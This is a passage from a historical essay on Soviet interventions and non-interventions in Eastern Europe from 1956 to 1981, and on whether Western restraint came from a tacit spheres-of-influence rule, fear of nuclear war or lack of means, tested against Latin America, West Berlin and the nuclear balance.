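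If Johnson sent this reply, he made the American concession explicit two days before the troops moved. Much of the Western press and some French officials already believed that Washington had given Moscow a green light.

Mlynář was in the room and had no obvious reason to invent the remark. But he was writing years later, and he admits he could not remember what Dubček said next that made Brezhnev storm out. At best, his account is evidence of what Brezhnev said, and Brezhnev had good reason to exaggerate because he wanted the men in front of him to sign an agreement and give up hope of outside help.

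Johnson and Kosygin did exchange letters at the right time. The Wilson Center's *Decisions of the Politburo of the Central Committee of the CPSU* (1968) shows that on 18 August, the date Brezhnev gave, the Politburo approved Kosygin's answer to a letter Johnson had written on 30 July. But this answer went from Moscow to Washington, and it was probably the letter about missile talks that Johnson received the next day. The decision does not describe either letter's contents, so it does not rule out a passage about Europe in Johnson's. More likely, Brezhnev exaggerated an exchange about arms control, or Mlynář misremembered it as something more.

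Other evidence counts against the story. On the night of the invasion Johnson's advisers were surprised and angry, and none mentioned such a message. Within days Rusk asked Dobrynin about rumours of an attack on Romania and cautioned him about its effect on American opinion. He would have had little reason to do so if the president had just conceded Romania without reservation. In Washington, Yalta also stood for the free elections that Moscow had promised and then prevented, so an American letter reaffirming Yalta would not necessarily have meant accepting Soviet control.

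A reply on 18 August would have come very late anyway, because the Politburo had made its provisional decision on 6 August. Brezhnev told the Czechoslovaks that he would have invaded even at the risk of war, but his remarks on 19 July suggest that he was much less bold when he still thought the risk was real. By August he had good reason to think that the Americans would not fight, and he could have concluded this from their conduct without any letter from Johnson.

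### The Brezhnev Doctrine

In September *Pravda* published a justification for the invasion, and Brezhnev repeated it in Warsaw in November. He argued that each socialist country could choose its own path as long as this did not endanger socialism at home or in the rest of the bloc. If hostile forces tried to restore capitalism in one country, he said, that concerned all the socialist countries, and they could use force if necessary. Western commentators called this the Brezhnev Doctrine, or the doctrine of limited sovereignty.

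The doctrine put into words what the Soviet Union had already done in Hungary, so Mastny thinks Western observers exaggerated its novelty. But it differed from what Moscow had said in 1956, when it published a declaration on equal relations with its allies just before the second attack on Budapest. In 1968 Moscow openly claimed a right to decide when an ally had gone too far, by standards so vague that even a loyal member of the Warsaw Pact could not be sure of meeting them. Brezhnev himself was not always willing to defend the idea. Time's *Yugoslavia* reported that when the Yugoslavs pressed him on a later visit, he seemed to dismiss limited sovereignty as a Western "fabrication".

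### What Moscow paid, and the return to arms talks

The invasion went badly politically. Moscow had planned to install a new government at once, but it could not find enough Czechoslovaks willing to serve, so it had to send Dubček back to Prague as party leader. Gustáv Husák replaced him in April 1969. The Soviet army also had supply problems. Food trains came late and columns missed their fuel depots, and Mastny believes that in a real war much of the force would soon have run out of fuel.

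Moscow's largest military loss was the Czechoslovak army, which had been an important part of the Pact's western front. Moscow disarmed it, purged some of its best officers and never fully trusted it again, and had to keep Soviet troops in the country instead. NATO stopped shrinking its forces, and Clifford told the cabinet that the invasion might help the administration resist demands in Congress to bring troops home from Europe. Many foreign Communists condemned the invasion, and China used it to attack the Soviet leadership.

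None of these setbacks came from a Western penalty that Washington kept in place for long. At the 23 August meeting, Dobrynin said he had instructions to tell Rusk, if the subject came up, that Moscow still wanted progress on missiles and the peaceful use of atomic energy. Rusk answered that Johnson was deeply committed to better relations but he could not yet say what American policy would be.

On 13 September, about three weeks after the invasion, Dobrynin asked Walt Rostow whether the United States would require an announcement of Soviet troop withdrawals from Czechoslovakia before the missile talks could begin. Rostow said it was setting no conditions. At the Pentagon, officials were discussing a plan for Johnson to approach Kosygin again about a meeting if Czechoslovakia stayed quiet for another week. Paul Nitze, the deputy defense secretary, objected angrily that Johnson was throwing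 away an advantage and that courting Kosygin would wreck NATO, as Fojtek recounts. In mid-October Charles Bohlen also warned Rusk, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Bohlen)* (1968), that Europeans would widely regard a summit as condoning the invasion.

Johnson left office in January 1969 without his summit. The missile talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, almost fourteen months after the date Kosygin had proposed. The invasion caused only part of this delay, because the new president, Nixon, wanted to review American strategy before negotiating and to bargain from a position of strength. The talks produced their first agreements in 1972. Soviet troops remained in Czechoslovakia until 1991.

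## Poland, Yugoslavia and Romania: threatened but not invaded

Poland, Yugoslavia and Romania also defied Moscow during the Cold War. No Western army would have come to defend them either, yet the Soviet Union did not invade them. Its leaders may have expected the people to fight, believed local leaders who pledged loyalty, or taken Western warnings seriously. Or they may never have meant to invade. The evidence is best for Poland, because notes survive from meetings where Soviet leaders discussed using force there in 1956 and 1980–81. Historians have found nothing comparable for Yugoslavia or Romania.

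### Poland, October 1956

In June 1956 workers in the Polish city of Poznań went on strike, and the Polish army killed several dozen people while restoring order. The shaken party leaders decided to bring back Władysław Gomułka, a Communist whom they had imprisoned for nationalism in Stalin's last years. They also planned to drop Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky from their Politburo. He was a Soviet officer whom Stalin had made Poland's defence minister. When the Polish Central Committee met on 19 October to approve the changes, Khrushchev flew to Warsaw uninvited with Mikoyan, Molotov, Kaganovich and Marshal Ivan Konev, the Warsaw Pact's commander. Soviet troops based in western Poland were already moving towards the capital.

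Gomułka demanded that the troops stop, and Khrushchev halted them. Meanwhile Poland's Internal Security Corps, whose commander supported Gomułka, took up positions around Warsaw, and party organisers at a car factory prepared to arm the workers. The regular army was harder to predict because Rokossovsky and other Soviet officers held many of its top posts. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that when he and Konev worked out which Polish regiments would obey Rokossovsky, the outlook was bleak.

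Gomułka promised that Poland would stay Communist and stay in the Warsaw Pact, and Khrushchev had good reason to believe him because Poland relied on the Soviet Union to guarantee its western border. Poland had taken over a large area of eastern Germany in 1945, and West Germany did not recognise the new border. Gomułka also let the Soviet troops remain. According to Békés's *Sixty Years On*, Moscow never seriously considered withdrawing them, though it offered Hungary a withdrawal later that month.

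Despite Gomułka's promise, the Presidium was still talking of putting an end to what was happening in Poland after Khrushchev flew home on 20 October, and it planned manoeuvres. On 21 October it decided to be patient and refrain from force, although the Polish Central Committee voted Rokossovsky off the Politburo the same day. Explaining the decision to allied leaders on 24 October, Khrushchev said it would be easy to find a reason for an armed conflict with Poland but very hard to end one.

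Mastny (1998), in *The Soviet Non-Invasion of Poland in 1980/81*, credits Gomułka with rallying the nation and facing down the Soviet leaders. Békés puts more weight on his promise that the reforms would not endanger Communist rule or the unity of the bloc. Neither explanation is enough on its own. The Hungarians were also willing to fight, and the Soviet army attacked them anyway. Dubček also pledged loyalty in 1968, but Brezhnev stopped believing Dubček would restrain the reformers. Gomułka could offer the Soviet leaders a party that still governed, and if they rejected the offer, they faced a war with a nation that supported him.

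The West issued no warnings against using force in Poland, so warnings cannot have influenced the Soviet decision. On 21 October, the day the Presidium decided against force, John Foster Dulles said in a television interview that he did not think the United States would send troops if the Soviet Union used force there. He thought sending them would start a world war.

### Yugoslavia after 1948

Yugoslavia's Communists had won power mostly with their own army. Soviet troops helped them take Belgrade in October 1944 but then moved on into Hungary. In June 1948, after Tito had resisted Soviet control of his army, economy and foreign policy, Stalin had Yugoslavia expelled from the Cominform, the organisation that linked Europe's main Communist parties. Tito had not wanted to leave, and delegates at a Yugoslav party congress the following month still cheered Stalin, but this loyalty did not satisfy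 Stalin, who wanted a leader who would obey him.

The bloc cut off trade, staged trials of alleged "Titoists" and caused frequent clashes on the Yugoslav border, and Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria enlarged their armies. It is uncertain whether Stalin intended to use those armies. Béla Király, a Hungarian general who fled to the West after 1956, claimed that an invasion was being prepared, and believed Stalin dropped it when the United States went to war in Korea in June 1950. Historians have found no Soviet order or approved plan to support this, and the Hungarian military plans they have studied deal mainly with defence.

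If Stalin did consider an invasion, he had to expect a long war. Tito's forces had fought the German and Italian occupiers from the mountains for four years, and their commanders did not owe their positions to Moscow.

The West helped Yugoslavia, but cautiously at first. American loans began in 1949. In December of that year the new American ambassador, George Allen, said after seeing President Truman that the United States was as opposed to aggression against Yugoslavia as against any other country. The two governments signed a military aid agreement only in November 1951. Over the next few years the United States supplied tanks, jet aircraft and other equipment worth more than half a billion dollars. These weapons came too late to explain why Stalin had not attacked in 1949 or 1950, though they made a later attack more difficult.

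Moscow also could not be sure which side Yugoslavia was on. Churchill and Stalin had split influence there evenly in 1944. Tito never joined NATO, but in 1953 and 1954 he signed treaties with two of its members, Greece and Turkey, and an attack on Yugoslavia might have drawn them in. The United States had not promised to fight for Yugoslavia, and Tito gave up American military aid in 1957, after he had made peace with Khrushchev. The evidence suggests that Tito survived mainly because of his own army, and that Western help and uncertainty about NATO added to the risk for Moscow.

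Yugoslavia's position worried Washington again in 1968. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, American officials mainly wanted to prevent similar action against Yugoslavia, Romania, and neutral Austria and Finland, according to RFE/RL's report on their papers.

### Romania, August to November 1968

Romania, unlike Yugoslavia, belonged to the Warsaw Pact, but it had been loosening its ties to Moscow for years. Soviet troops had left in 1958, and in 1964 the government openly sought American economic help. Romania took no part in the invasion of Czechoslovakia. On 21 August 1968 its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, condemned the invasion before a large crowd in Bucharest and announced that Romania would form armed workers' guards. Three days later, in a message that Gheorghiu quotes, the Soviet party called Romania's position "reckless and wrong" and complained of an "unhealthy clamor" there.

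Within days Washington heard rumours that Romania would be next. Rusk told Dobrynin that the rumours had not come from the Romanians. According to the telegram in the CIA files, Dobrynin answered that he had heard nothing of the kind and did not believe it.

American officials drew up plans in case he was wrong. *Information Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Leddy)* (1968), sent to Rusk on 24 August, listed six possible steps, none of which would have sent troops or weapons to Romania. NATO would make its precautions visible, and the United States would send back to Europe the forces it was then withdrawing. It would also reinforce Berlin, put more marines in the Mediterranean, discourage cultural and scientific contacts with the invaders, and prepare military aid for Yugoslavia if Tito asked for it.

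Johnson gave his public warning on 30 August, in a speech to milk producers in San Antonio. He mentioned rumours that the Soviet Union might repeat its action elsewhere in Eastern Europe and warned against unleashing "the dogs of war", but he named no penalty. Rusk saw Dobrynin the same evening. He also told him that any move against Berlin, where American troops were stationed, would be of the "gravest possible concern", according to the catalogue summary of the LBJ Library's *Telephone conversation # 13351, transcript, JIM JONES? and DEAN RUSK, 8/30/1968, 10:25PM* (1968).

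The next day Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, sent him a draft letter to Kosygin in *Telegram From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson, in Texas*. The draft, which Rusk and Clifford had approved, asked the Soviet government to "hold its hand" if it was considering a move against Romania. It noted that two world wars had begun with events in Eastern Europe, and assured Kosygin that neither the United States nor its allies meant to do anything in the region that might threaten Soviet security. Rostow's brother Eugene had proposed a similar mixture of warning and assurance in May. There is no evidence that Johnson sent the letter.

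Dobrynin called on Rusk at home that weekend to tell him not to worry about Romania. Gulick reported for the Associated Press, in *Less Fear Over Rumania*, that officials in Washington took this as a reply to Johnson's speech but stressed that it was not a firm commitment. The timing suggests that Johnson's warning worked but does not prove it, because a Soviet government that had never planned to invade would have given the same assurance. Dobrynin had already given it a week before the speech.

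Washington had not found clear signs of an invasion either. The National Security Council's *CIA Report on the situation in Czechoslovakia and Romania* (1968), dated the day after the speech, called news accounts of troop movements unfounded. On 1 September Romania's acting foreign minister told the American ambassador that his government had no information about troops massing on its borders, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Romania to the Department of State* (1968). A day later the State Department still thought the evidence inconclusive.

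The West's strongest words came in mid-November. NATO's ministers had moved their year-end meeting forward by a month because of Czechoslovakia (NATO (1968)). They warned that Soviet intervention affecting Europe or the Mediterranean "would create an international crisis with grave consequences". JTA's *NATO Ministerial Council Warns Soviet Union of Mediterranean Intervention* called the text deliberately vague, because it did not name the countries in danger. This let the allies warn against a Soviet move on Romania, Yugoslavia or Austria without promising to defend any of them. The warning came eleven weeks after the August rumours, so it cannot explain why Soviet troops had stayed out of Romania.

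Romania's domestic politics offer a simpler explanation. Békés argues that Moscow never let an ally be independent at home and abroad at the same time. Hungary and Poland later had fairly liberal internal policies and in return stayed loyal in foreign affairs. Moscow allowed Romania a show of independence abroad, but Romania's internal system stayed in many ways harsher than the Soviet one. Ceaușescu did not need to pledge that the party would keep its monopoly on power, since his police and censors were already enforcing it. Romania's foreign policy mostly just irritated Moscow, whereas a free press in Prague might spread ideas to Ukraine or Poland.

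The workers' guards may have made an invasion harder, but no Soviet document shows that anyone in Moscow took them into account. In December Rusk told the Romanian ambassador that the United States could not accept the Brezhnev Doctrine. He said it "could lead to titanic struggle" among a few great powers, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Romania* (1968).

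### The Mikoyan Doctrine

Soviet leaders could also get what they wanted without invading if a local government would use force for them. Békés calls this the Mikoyan Doctrine, after Mikoyan's advice on Hungary on 23 October 1956. The doctrine was that Moscow should first look for a political solution in a crisis. If force was needed, Moscow should rely on local forces and keep the Soviet army out if at all possible.

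Békés thinks the Soviet leaders learned from rejecting that advice and afterwards turned to the doctrine instinctively. By his count, Moscow tried it for eight months in Czechoslovakia and for more than a year and a half in Afghanistan before invading each country. It first succeeded in Poland in 1981.

Békés coined the name and infers the doctrine from what Soviet leaders did. Moscow preferred that local leaders use their own forces to keep control, but it could still invade when those leaders disappointed it, as it did in Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Even when the doctrine worked, people faced their own country's police and army instead of a foreign army, and a Western warning against invasion did nothing to protect them from that.

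### Poland, 1980: the invasion that Moscow postponed

Strikes in the summer of 1980 forced the Polish government to accept Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had nearly ten million members. On 25 August the Soviet Politburo set up a commission on Poland under Mikhail Suslov. *Soviet Deliberations During the Polish Crisis, 1980-1981* (Kramer 1999) finds that four of its members dominated the discussions: Suslov, Gromyko, the defence minister Dmitri Ustinov and the KGB chief Yuri Andropov. As ambassador in Budapest in 1956, Andropov had pressed Moscow to send in troops.

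On 1 December the Soviet chief of staff showed two visiting Polish officers a plan for the entry of 18 Warsaw Pact divisions, 15 of them Soviet. The divisions would cross the border under cover of an exercise and take up positions near the main cities, while Polish troops stayed in their barracks. Moscow expected the Polish government to help. Mastny reports that American intelligence intercepted Soviet estimates of how many more troops Moscow would need without that help.

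| Polish response | Divisions |
|---|---|
| The authorities cooperate | 18, as planned |
| The authorities do not cooperate | At least 30 |
| Poles organise resistance | Up to 45 |

The plan called for slightly fewer divisions than the invasion of Czechoslovakia had used. But by December 1980 the Soviet army was also fighting in Afghanistan, so sending 45 divisions to Poland would have been a very heavy burden.

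The American government knew much of this from satellites and from Ryszard Kukliński, a colonel on the Polish general staff. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, wanted to avoid sending Moscow the wrong signals, as he believed Washington had done in 1956 and 1968. In a hot line message on 3 December, Carter assured Brezhnev that the United States did not mean to exploit the crisis to change the balance of power in Europe, according to the U.S. Department of State. He also warned that an invasion would seriously damage relations, and the White House publicised the Soviet build-up the same day. Carter alerted European governments and even China and India, according to *Deterrence through publicising*, from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN).

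Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, summoned the senior Soviet diplomat in London that day and asked for assurances. But a British message in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation shows that the British government was less convinced by the American assessment than the US government was.

Brezhnev and the other Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow on 5 December 1980. The Polish party leader, Stanisław Kania, promised to defeat Solidarity by political means. The East German, Czechoslovak and Bulgarian leaders did not believe him and called for force. Afterwards Kania saw Brezhnev alone and, by his own account, told him that an invasion would set off a national uprising. He recalled Brezhnev answering "without you we won't go in", but warning that this might change if complications arose. Two days later, *Situation in Poland White House Statement* (Carter, 1980) announced that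 preparations for a possible invasion appeared to be complete.

Kania told this story years later, and it flatters him, but other evidence fits it. Brezhnev left armed intervention out of his closing speech on 5 December, and Politburo minutes from the following week show that Kania had made a good impression in Moscow. Kania had also combined a pledge of loyalty with a warning of resistance, much as Gomułka had in 1956, though Kania had far less control over his country.

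Mastny finds that Carter's warnings had no noticeable effect, partly because Soviet leaders had already dismissed a president who had just lost an election. The Atlantic Council argues that the American signals were credible, citing more than twenty allied divisions along the Iron Curtain and over 300,000 American troops in Europe. But those troops were there to defend NATO territory, and Carter did not threaten to send them into Poland. Large Western armies were also in West Germany when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The warnings did deny Moscow surprise and may have strengthened the case for waiting, but the Soviet records that historians have seen give stronger evidence that the Poles were the reason Moscow did not invade.

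### Poland, 1981: martial law

Instead of invading, Moscow pressed the Polish leaders to crush Solidarity themselves. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the defence minister, became prime minister in February 1981 and had a plan for martial law ready within weeks. In March, men acting under police protection beat up several union activists in Bydgoszcz. Solidarity answered with a four-hour strike that brought the country to a standstill. Polish commanders who had promised to follow any order now told Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Warsaw Pact's commander, that they could not rely on 50 to 60 per cent of their soldiers. They hinted that some units might rebel if allied troops marched in.

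On 2 April Brezhnev complained that the Polish leaders listen to advice and agree with it "but in practice do nothing" (RRCHNM's *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo* (1981)). Kania and Jaruzelski told Andropov and Ustinov soon afterwards that both an invasion and martial law were impossible. Mastny thinks Moscow had effectively given up the military option by the end of that week. In October Jaruzelski replaced Kania as party leader while keeping his other posts.

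By December Jaruzelski was preparing to act but wanted a promise of Soviet troops in case he failed. The Politburo discussed this on 10 December, three days before he imposed martial law. According to the Wilson Center's *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo* (1981), Andropov said that Moscow could not risk sending troops and would have to accept even Solidarity's control of Poland. Gromyko and the Moscow party chief, Viktor Grishin, also ruled out an invasion. The members still strongly favoured martial law but said the Poles must decide for themselves. Andropov's only military worry was the supply lines to East Germany, which ran through Poland.

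Suslov reminded his colleagues that the Poles opposed the entry of troops. He said that sending them in would mean "a catastrophe", and thought it would ruin years of Soviet peace diplomacy. Andropov said that the sanctions Western governments had already agreed on would be "very burdensome for us". His remark is the best documentary evidence from any of these crises that a Western penalty influenced a Soviet decision not to invade. But Andropov put the Soviet Union's own condition first, and Mastny concludes that no specific Western policy had much influence on Moscow's conduct. The threat of sanctions probably added to doubts that Polish resistance and the war in Afghanistan had already created.

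Jaruzelski complained to Kulikov on 11 December that Moscow was distancing itself from him, but he went ahead without a promise of Soviet military backing. On the night of 12–13 December the Polish army and police occupied the streets, cut the telephone lines and interned thousands of Solidarity's members. Police shot nine striking miners at the Wujek coal mine. Jaruzelski later said that he had saved Poland from a Soviet invasion. The Politburo transcript is strong evidence against this, because it shows that he asked for military backing and the Soviet leaders refused.

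The crackdown surprised the US government. American warnings had focused on Soviet troops, and in February a State Department spokesman, William Dyess, had suggested that the United States would regard it as a Polish matter if Polish forces were used to restore order. The department quickly added that such action would also concern it greatly, but planning for the crackdown continued in Warsaw. President Ronald Reagan imposed mild sanctions on both Poland and the Soviet Union after martial law began.

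Historians disagree about what Moscow would have done if the Polish army had refused to act. The Wilson Center's *Looking Back at the Cold War* (2016) argues that the Soviet Union would surely have invaded in 1982. Mastny thinks Moscow would more likely have accepted a Poland without Communist rule, as Andropov said it would. General Viktor Dubynin, a Soviet tank commander in Belorussia, recalled orders to be ready to enter Poland on 14 December, but Kulikov denied that any troops were on alert, and Western intelligence saw no sign of an alert. Kramer warns that the documentary record is still too fragmentary for firm conclusions. In March 1979 the Politburo had also ruled out sending troops to Afghanistan, but it sent them nine months later.

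## Tacit agreement, fear of war or lack of means: comparing the explanations

Moscow's restraint in Poland and Romania depended mostly on conditions inside those countries. Western restraint varied much less. From the East Berlin uprising of 1953 to martial law in Poland in 1981, no Western government sent troops across the line where the armies had stopped in 1945. This was true whether the people on the other side fought, went on strike or argued with tank crews.

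An unspoken rule of mutual restraint, fear of nuclear war and lack of means would each have led the West not to defend Hungary or Czechoslovakia, so those two cases alone cannot show which was the cause. Latin America is a better test, because there the United States was the dominant power and the Soviet Union the outsider. West Berlin is also a better test, because the West promised to defend it even though Soviet forces surrounded it.

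| Main cause of restraint | Eastern Europe | Latin America | West Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspoken rule | The West withholds even cheap, safe help | Moscow stays out even where it could act | Each side leaves the other's half of the city alone |
| Fear of nuclear war | The West gives only safe help, and is bolder when far ahead in nuclear weapons | Moscow avoids any clash with American forces | The West avoids promises that could lead to war |
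| Lack of means | The West acts wherever it can get in | Moscow acts once it can get in | The West does not promise to hold a city it cannot defend |

### The unspoken rule

The American diplomat George Kennan proposed such a rule in early 1945, in a letter to Charles Bohlen, later the ambassador in Moscow. He suggested that the two sides divide Europe "frankly into spheres of influence" and keep out of each other's (quoted in Nyyssönen 2016, *Spheres of influence*). Bohlen replied that a democracy could not make foreign policy that way.

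The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 how a rule could arise without talks. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose these because each person expected the other to think of them, though neither was better in itself. Schelling argued that opponents in a war can settle on limits in the same way if the limits are conspicuous enough, such as a river or a ban on a whole type of weapon. The line of 1945 was conspicuous. If a small Western force had entered western Hungary, there would have been no obvious place where both sides would expect it to stop.

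Paul Keal's *Contemporary understanding about spheres of influence* (1983) makes the case that the United States and the Soviet Union had a tacit understanding. The United States denounced the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia but acquiesced in it. The Soviet Union had acted much as the United States had in Latin America, and the two governments justified themselves with similar doctrines. Both denied having an understanding. Washington could not admit to one because spheres of influence contradict the legal equality of states, and Moscow could not because it claimed to be acting for socialism rather than for itself.

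The historian John Lewis Gaddis extended the idea in a 1986 article on what he called the "long peace", listing respect for spheres of influence among the rules that had kept the two powers from fighting. Kanet (1990), in *Superpower Cooperation in Eastern Europe*, thinks the main rules had been established through practice by 1956. He says each power was to avoid directly challenging the other's core interests, intervening in its sphere, or doing anything likely to bring their forces into conflict. But a government that avoids a clash out of fear is not following a separate rule. Tacit agreement is a separate explanation only if governments would have kept to the rules even when breaking them was safe.

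Bekes makes a related distinction between real and apparent crises. He counts Berlin in 1948 and 1958–61, Korea and Cuba as real East-West crises. He considers Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland serious crises within the Soviet bloc but only apparent ones between the blocs, because neither side threatened the other's interests. He adds that the public mistook them for East-West conflicts but policymakers did not. This describes Johnson's advisers in 1968 fairly well, but not Eisenhower, who feared in 1956 that the Hungarian revolt might lead to global war. The distinction is also partly circular. Hungary counts as an apparent crisis largely because the West did not intervene, so the label cannot explain why the West stayed out.

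Some American conduct does suggest a rule. In 1956 Washington neither recognised Hungary's neutrality nor threatened to break off talks with Moscow, and in 1968 Rusk publicly denied having warned the Soviet Union. Warnings and recognition would have taken little effort and carried much less risk than sending troops. But American officials had other reasons for holding back, including hopes for arms control and the belief that a warning would give Moscow a pretext.

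The West did intervene in Albania. From 1949 until the early 1950s, British and American intelligence sent armed Albanian exiles there by boat and parachute to start a revolt against the Communist government. Albanian security forces caught or killed most of them. Albania had a long coast, and NSC 174 warned that military action would probably start a global war, except possibly there. Britain and the United States were therefore ready to interfere in the Soviet sphere, at least covertly, in the country where access was easiest and war least likely.

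Eisenhower also disliked the idea of fixed lines. According to Nyyssönen, during a discussion of Asia at a National Security Council meeting in December 1954, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson said that the United States needed a sphere of influence but must not make this public. Eisenhower objected that telling an enemy where he may not step invites him to seize everything short of that line. His assurances over Hungary two years later came close to drawing such a line.

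### Did Moscow stay out of Latin America?

If the two powers had a mutual rule, the Soviet Union should have left Latin America to the United States. The first test of this came in June 1954, when exiles armed and organised by the CIA invaded Guatemala to overthrow President Jacobo Árbenz. He had legalised the Communist party, and his land reform threatened the American-owned United Fruit Company.

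Getchell (2015), in *Revisiting the 1954 Coup in Guatemala*, used Soviet party archives to find out what Moscow did for Árbenz. Before the invasion, Czechoslovakia had sold Guatemala one shipment of outdated German weapons captured in the Second World War. When the invasion began, the Guatemalan foreign minister sent Moscow an urgent appeal. The Soviet government published it and condemned the attack at the United Nations, but sent no further material help. Árbenz resigned on 27 June 1954. Nagy's appeal to the West two years later had much the same result.

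At the Security Council, the Soviet delegate vetoed a proposal to refer the invasion to the Organization of American States, where Washington had more influence. Lodge, the American ambassador, told him to "stay out of this hemisphere", and the public galleries cheered, according to Time's *GUATEMALA*. The United States Information Agency, which produced American propaganda abroad, presented the veto as evidence of a coordinated Communist operation. Washington evidently thought it had a sphere of influence to protect, but it did not treat Moscow as a partner that respected that sphere.

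On 24 June Lodge also told the British and French delegates that if they took an independent line in an area vital to the United States, it would feel entitled to do the same in areas vital to them, such as Egypt and Tunisia. Both abstained the next day, and the Council voted 5 to 4 not to take up the case again. The United States still did not support Britain and France over Suez in 1956.

Moscow had several reasons for not defending Árbenz that had nothing to do with a tacit rule. Getchell points to the power struggle after Stalin's death, the wish for better relations with Washington and a dogmatic distrust of non-Communist reformers. The Soviet Union also had diplomatic relations with only three Latin American countries and no forces able to fight so far from home. The coup increased Soviet interest in the region. Moscow expanded its news services there, and in January 1956 Bulganin offered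 Latin American countries more trade. Moscow would hardly have done this if it had accepted that the region was closed to it.

In Cuba, Moscow had both an invitation and time to act. Fidel Castro took power in 1959 and soon turned to the Soviet Union for trade and weapons. In July 1960 Khrushchev said that Soviet rockets could, figuratively speaking, support the Cubans if the United States attacked. When about 1,400 CIA-trained exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, he promised Castro's government all necessary help. Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days, so Khrushchev did not have to show how much help he meant.

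The following year Khrushchev sent about 42,000 troops to Cuba, along with nuclear missiles that could reach much of the United States. He wanted both to protect Castro and to make up for the Soviet Union's shortage of intercontinental missiles, and historians disagree about which mattered more. President John F. Kennedy blockaded the island in October 1962 and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed, and in return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

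Cuba is the strongest evidence against a mutual rule. The Soviet Union armed a state about 150 kilometres from Florida, stationed its own troops there and promised to help it resist an American attack. It had to withdraw its missiles, but Castro's government survived as a Soviet ally. The Americans also found that Soviet soldiers on the island made an invasion more dangerous. Western troops in Budapest might have had a similar effect on Soviet planning, but they would have had to arrive before the second Soviet attack.

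By 1965 its experience with Cuba had made Washington less willing to wait. In April rebels in the Dominican Republic tried to restore Juan Bosch, an elected president whom the army had removed in 1963. US Marines landed on 28 April, and another 22,000 American troops followed. Galati, in *Military Intervention in Latin America*, connects the landing with Washington's determination to prevent a "second Cuba". According to a summary of Gleijeses's *Hope Denied*, American forces quickly took control of all of the country except downtown Santo Domingo.

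Moscow brought the American landing in the Dominican Republic before the UN Security Council with a letter on 1 May 1965. *The USSR, Cuba, and the UN in the 1965 Dominican Crisis* (Paranzino, 2025) describes how Soviet diplomats used the crisis to challenge American dominance and present their country as a defender of international law. The Soviet Union had no army to send there. President Johnson declared that the American nations would not permit another Communist government in the hemisphere, and three years later Brezhnev claimed a similar right over socialist countries.

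Lack of means explains where each power intervened better than a mutual rule does. Each could coerce small states near its own territory because it had an army close by and its rival did not. Moscow stayed out of Guatemala and the Dominican Republic, where it had no way in, and entered Cuba when it found one. Several scholars have concluded from the resemblance between the two powers' interventions that both followed the same rules. Philip Windsor, whose work Hast discusses, saw the same permanent, built-in kind of intervention in Eastern Europe and in Latin America. But similar behaviour does not prove that the two powers had a bargain.

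### West Berlin

West Berlin lay more than 150 kilometres inside East Germany. In 1961 about 11,000 American, British and French soldiers guarded its roughly two million people, while around twenty Soviet divisions were stationed in East Germany. The Western soldiers could not have held the city for long. The West still did not give it up, so poor access alone does not explain why it did not defend Hungary or Czechoslovakia.

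The Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. Washington first considered forcing its way through on the ground, but it and the British chose to supply the city by air. As Kanet notes, Soviet forces did not directly challenge the airlift. Schelling concluded from situations like this that a government does better if its opponent has to make the next dangerous move. An armoured column would have had to fight its way past a Soviet roadblock, whereas the aircraft could keep landing unless Soviet forces shot them down. In Hungary, however, Soviet troops were already there, so the West would have had to start the fighting.

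Khrushchev renewed the pressure in November 1958 by demanding that Western troops leave West Berlin within six months. In July 1961 Kennedy announced an increase in American forces and said that an attack on the city would count as an attack on all the allies. On 13 August East German troops and police closed the border inside the city to stop East Germans from leaving, and soon began building the Wall. Kennedy sent 1,500 more soldiers to West Berlin, but the allies left the Wall alone. Kanet reports that Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that no responsible official in Washington, West Germany or West Berlin had recommended using force to tear it down.

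The unspoken rule fits this outcome well, because each side kept its own half of the city and left the other half alone. But the Western commitment to West Berlin was public. The United States had troops there, covered by the North Atlantic Treaty, and successive presidents had promised to stay. Losing the city would also have made West Germans doubt every other American promise. Nagy's Hungary had none of these advantages. The West defended West Berlin despite its fear of nuclear war, but that fear strongly influenced its methods. It used aircraft in 1948 and reinforcements in 1961 instead of attacking the forces blocking the way.

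### The nuclear balance in 1956 and 1968

If fear of nuclear war explains Western restraint, Washington should have been bolder when the Soviet Union had fewer weapons. The American warhead totals below come from figures the US government later released, and the Soviet totals are Western estimates.

| | 1956 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| American warheads | about 3,700 | about 29,600 |
| Soviet warheads | about 400 | about 9,400 |
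| American lead | about 9 to 1 | about 3 to 1 |
| American land-based intercontinental missiles | none | 1,054 |
| Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles | none | about 900 |

In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union were near parity only in land-based missiles. The United States still had three times as many warheads, and far more bombers and submarine missiles. But this lead did little to protect American cities once the Soviet Union could retaliate after a first strike.

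Few Soviet weapons could reach America in 1956, yet the United States did not intervene then either. Nuclear weapons may have made no difference, but even the smaller arsenal was probably frightening enough, as Eisenhower's diary entry that January suggests. Soviet bombers could also reach London and Paris much more easily than New York, so intervention would have put America's allies at greater risk than America itself. The number of Soviet warheads likely to get through mattered more in deterring intervention than the ratio between the two arsenals.

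The growth of Soviet forces may help explain why American officials discussed military options in 1956 but not in 1968. Another reason is that the Hungarians were fighting and asked for help, and the Czechoslovaks did neither.

An earlier case suggests that fear of nuclear retaliation was not the whole explanation. When the Communists seized power in Prague in February 1948, the United States had about fifty atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, yet Washington did little except protest. Unlike in 1956 and 1968, there was no invading army to oppose. But a war would have exposed Western Europe to the Soviet army, which was far larger than the Western forces there and which American bombs could not have stopped quickly.

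### A simple decision rule

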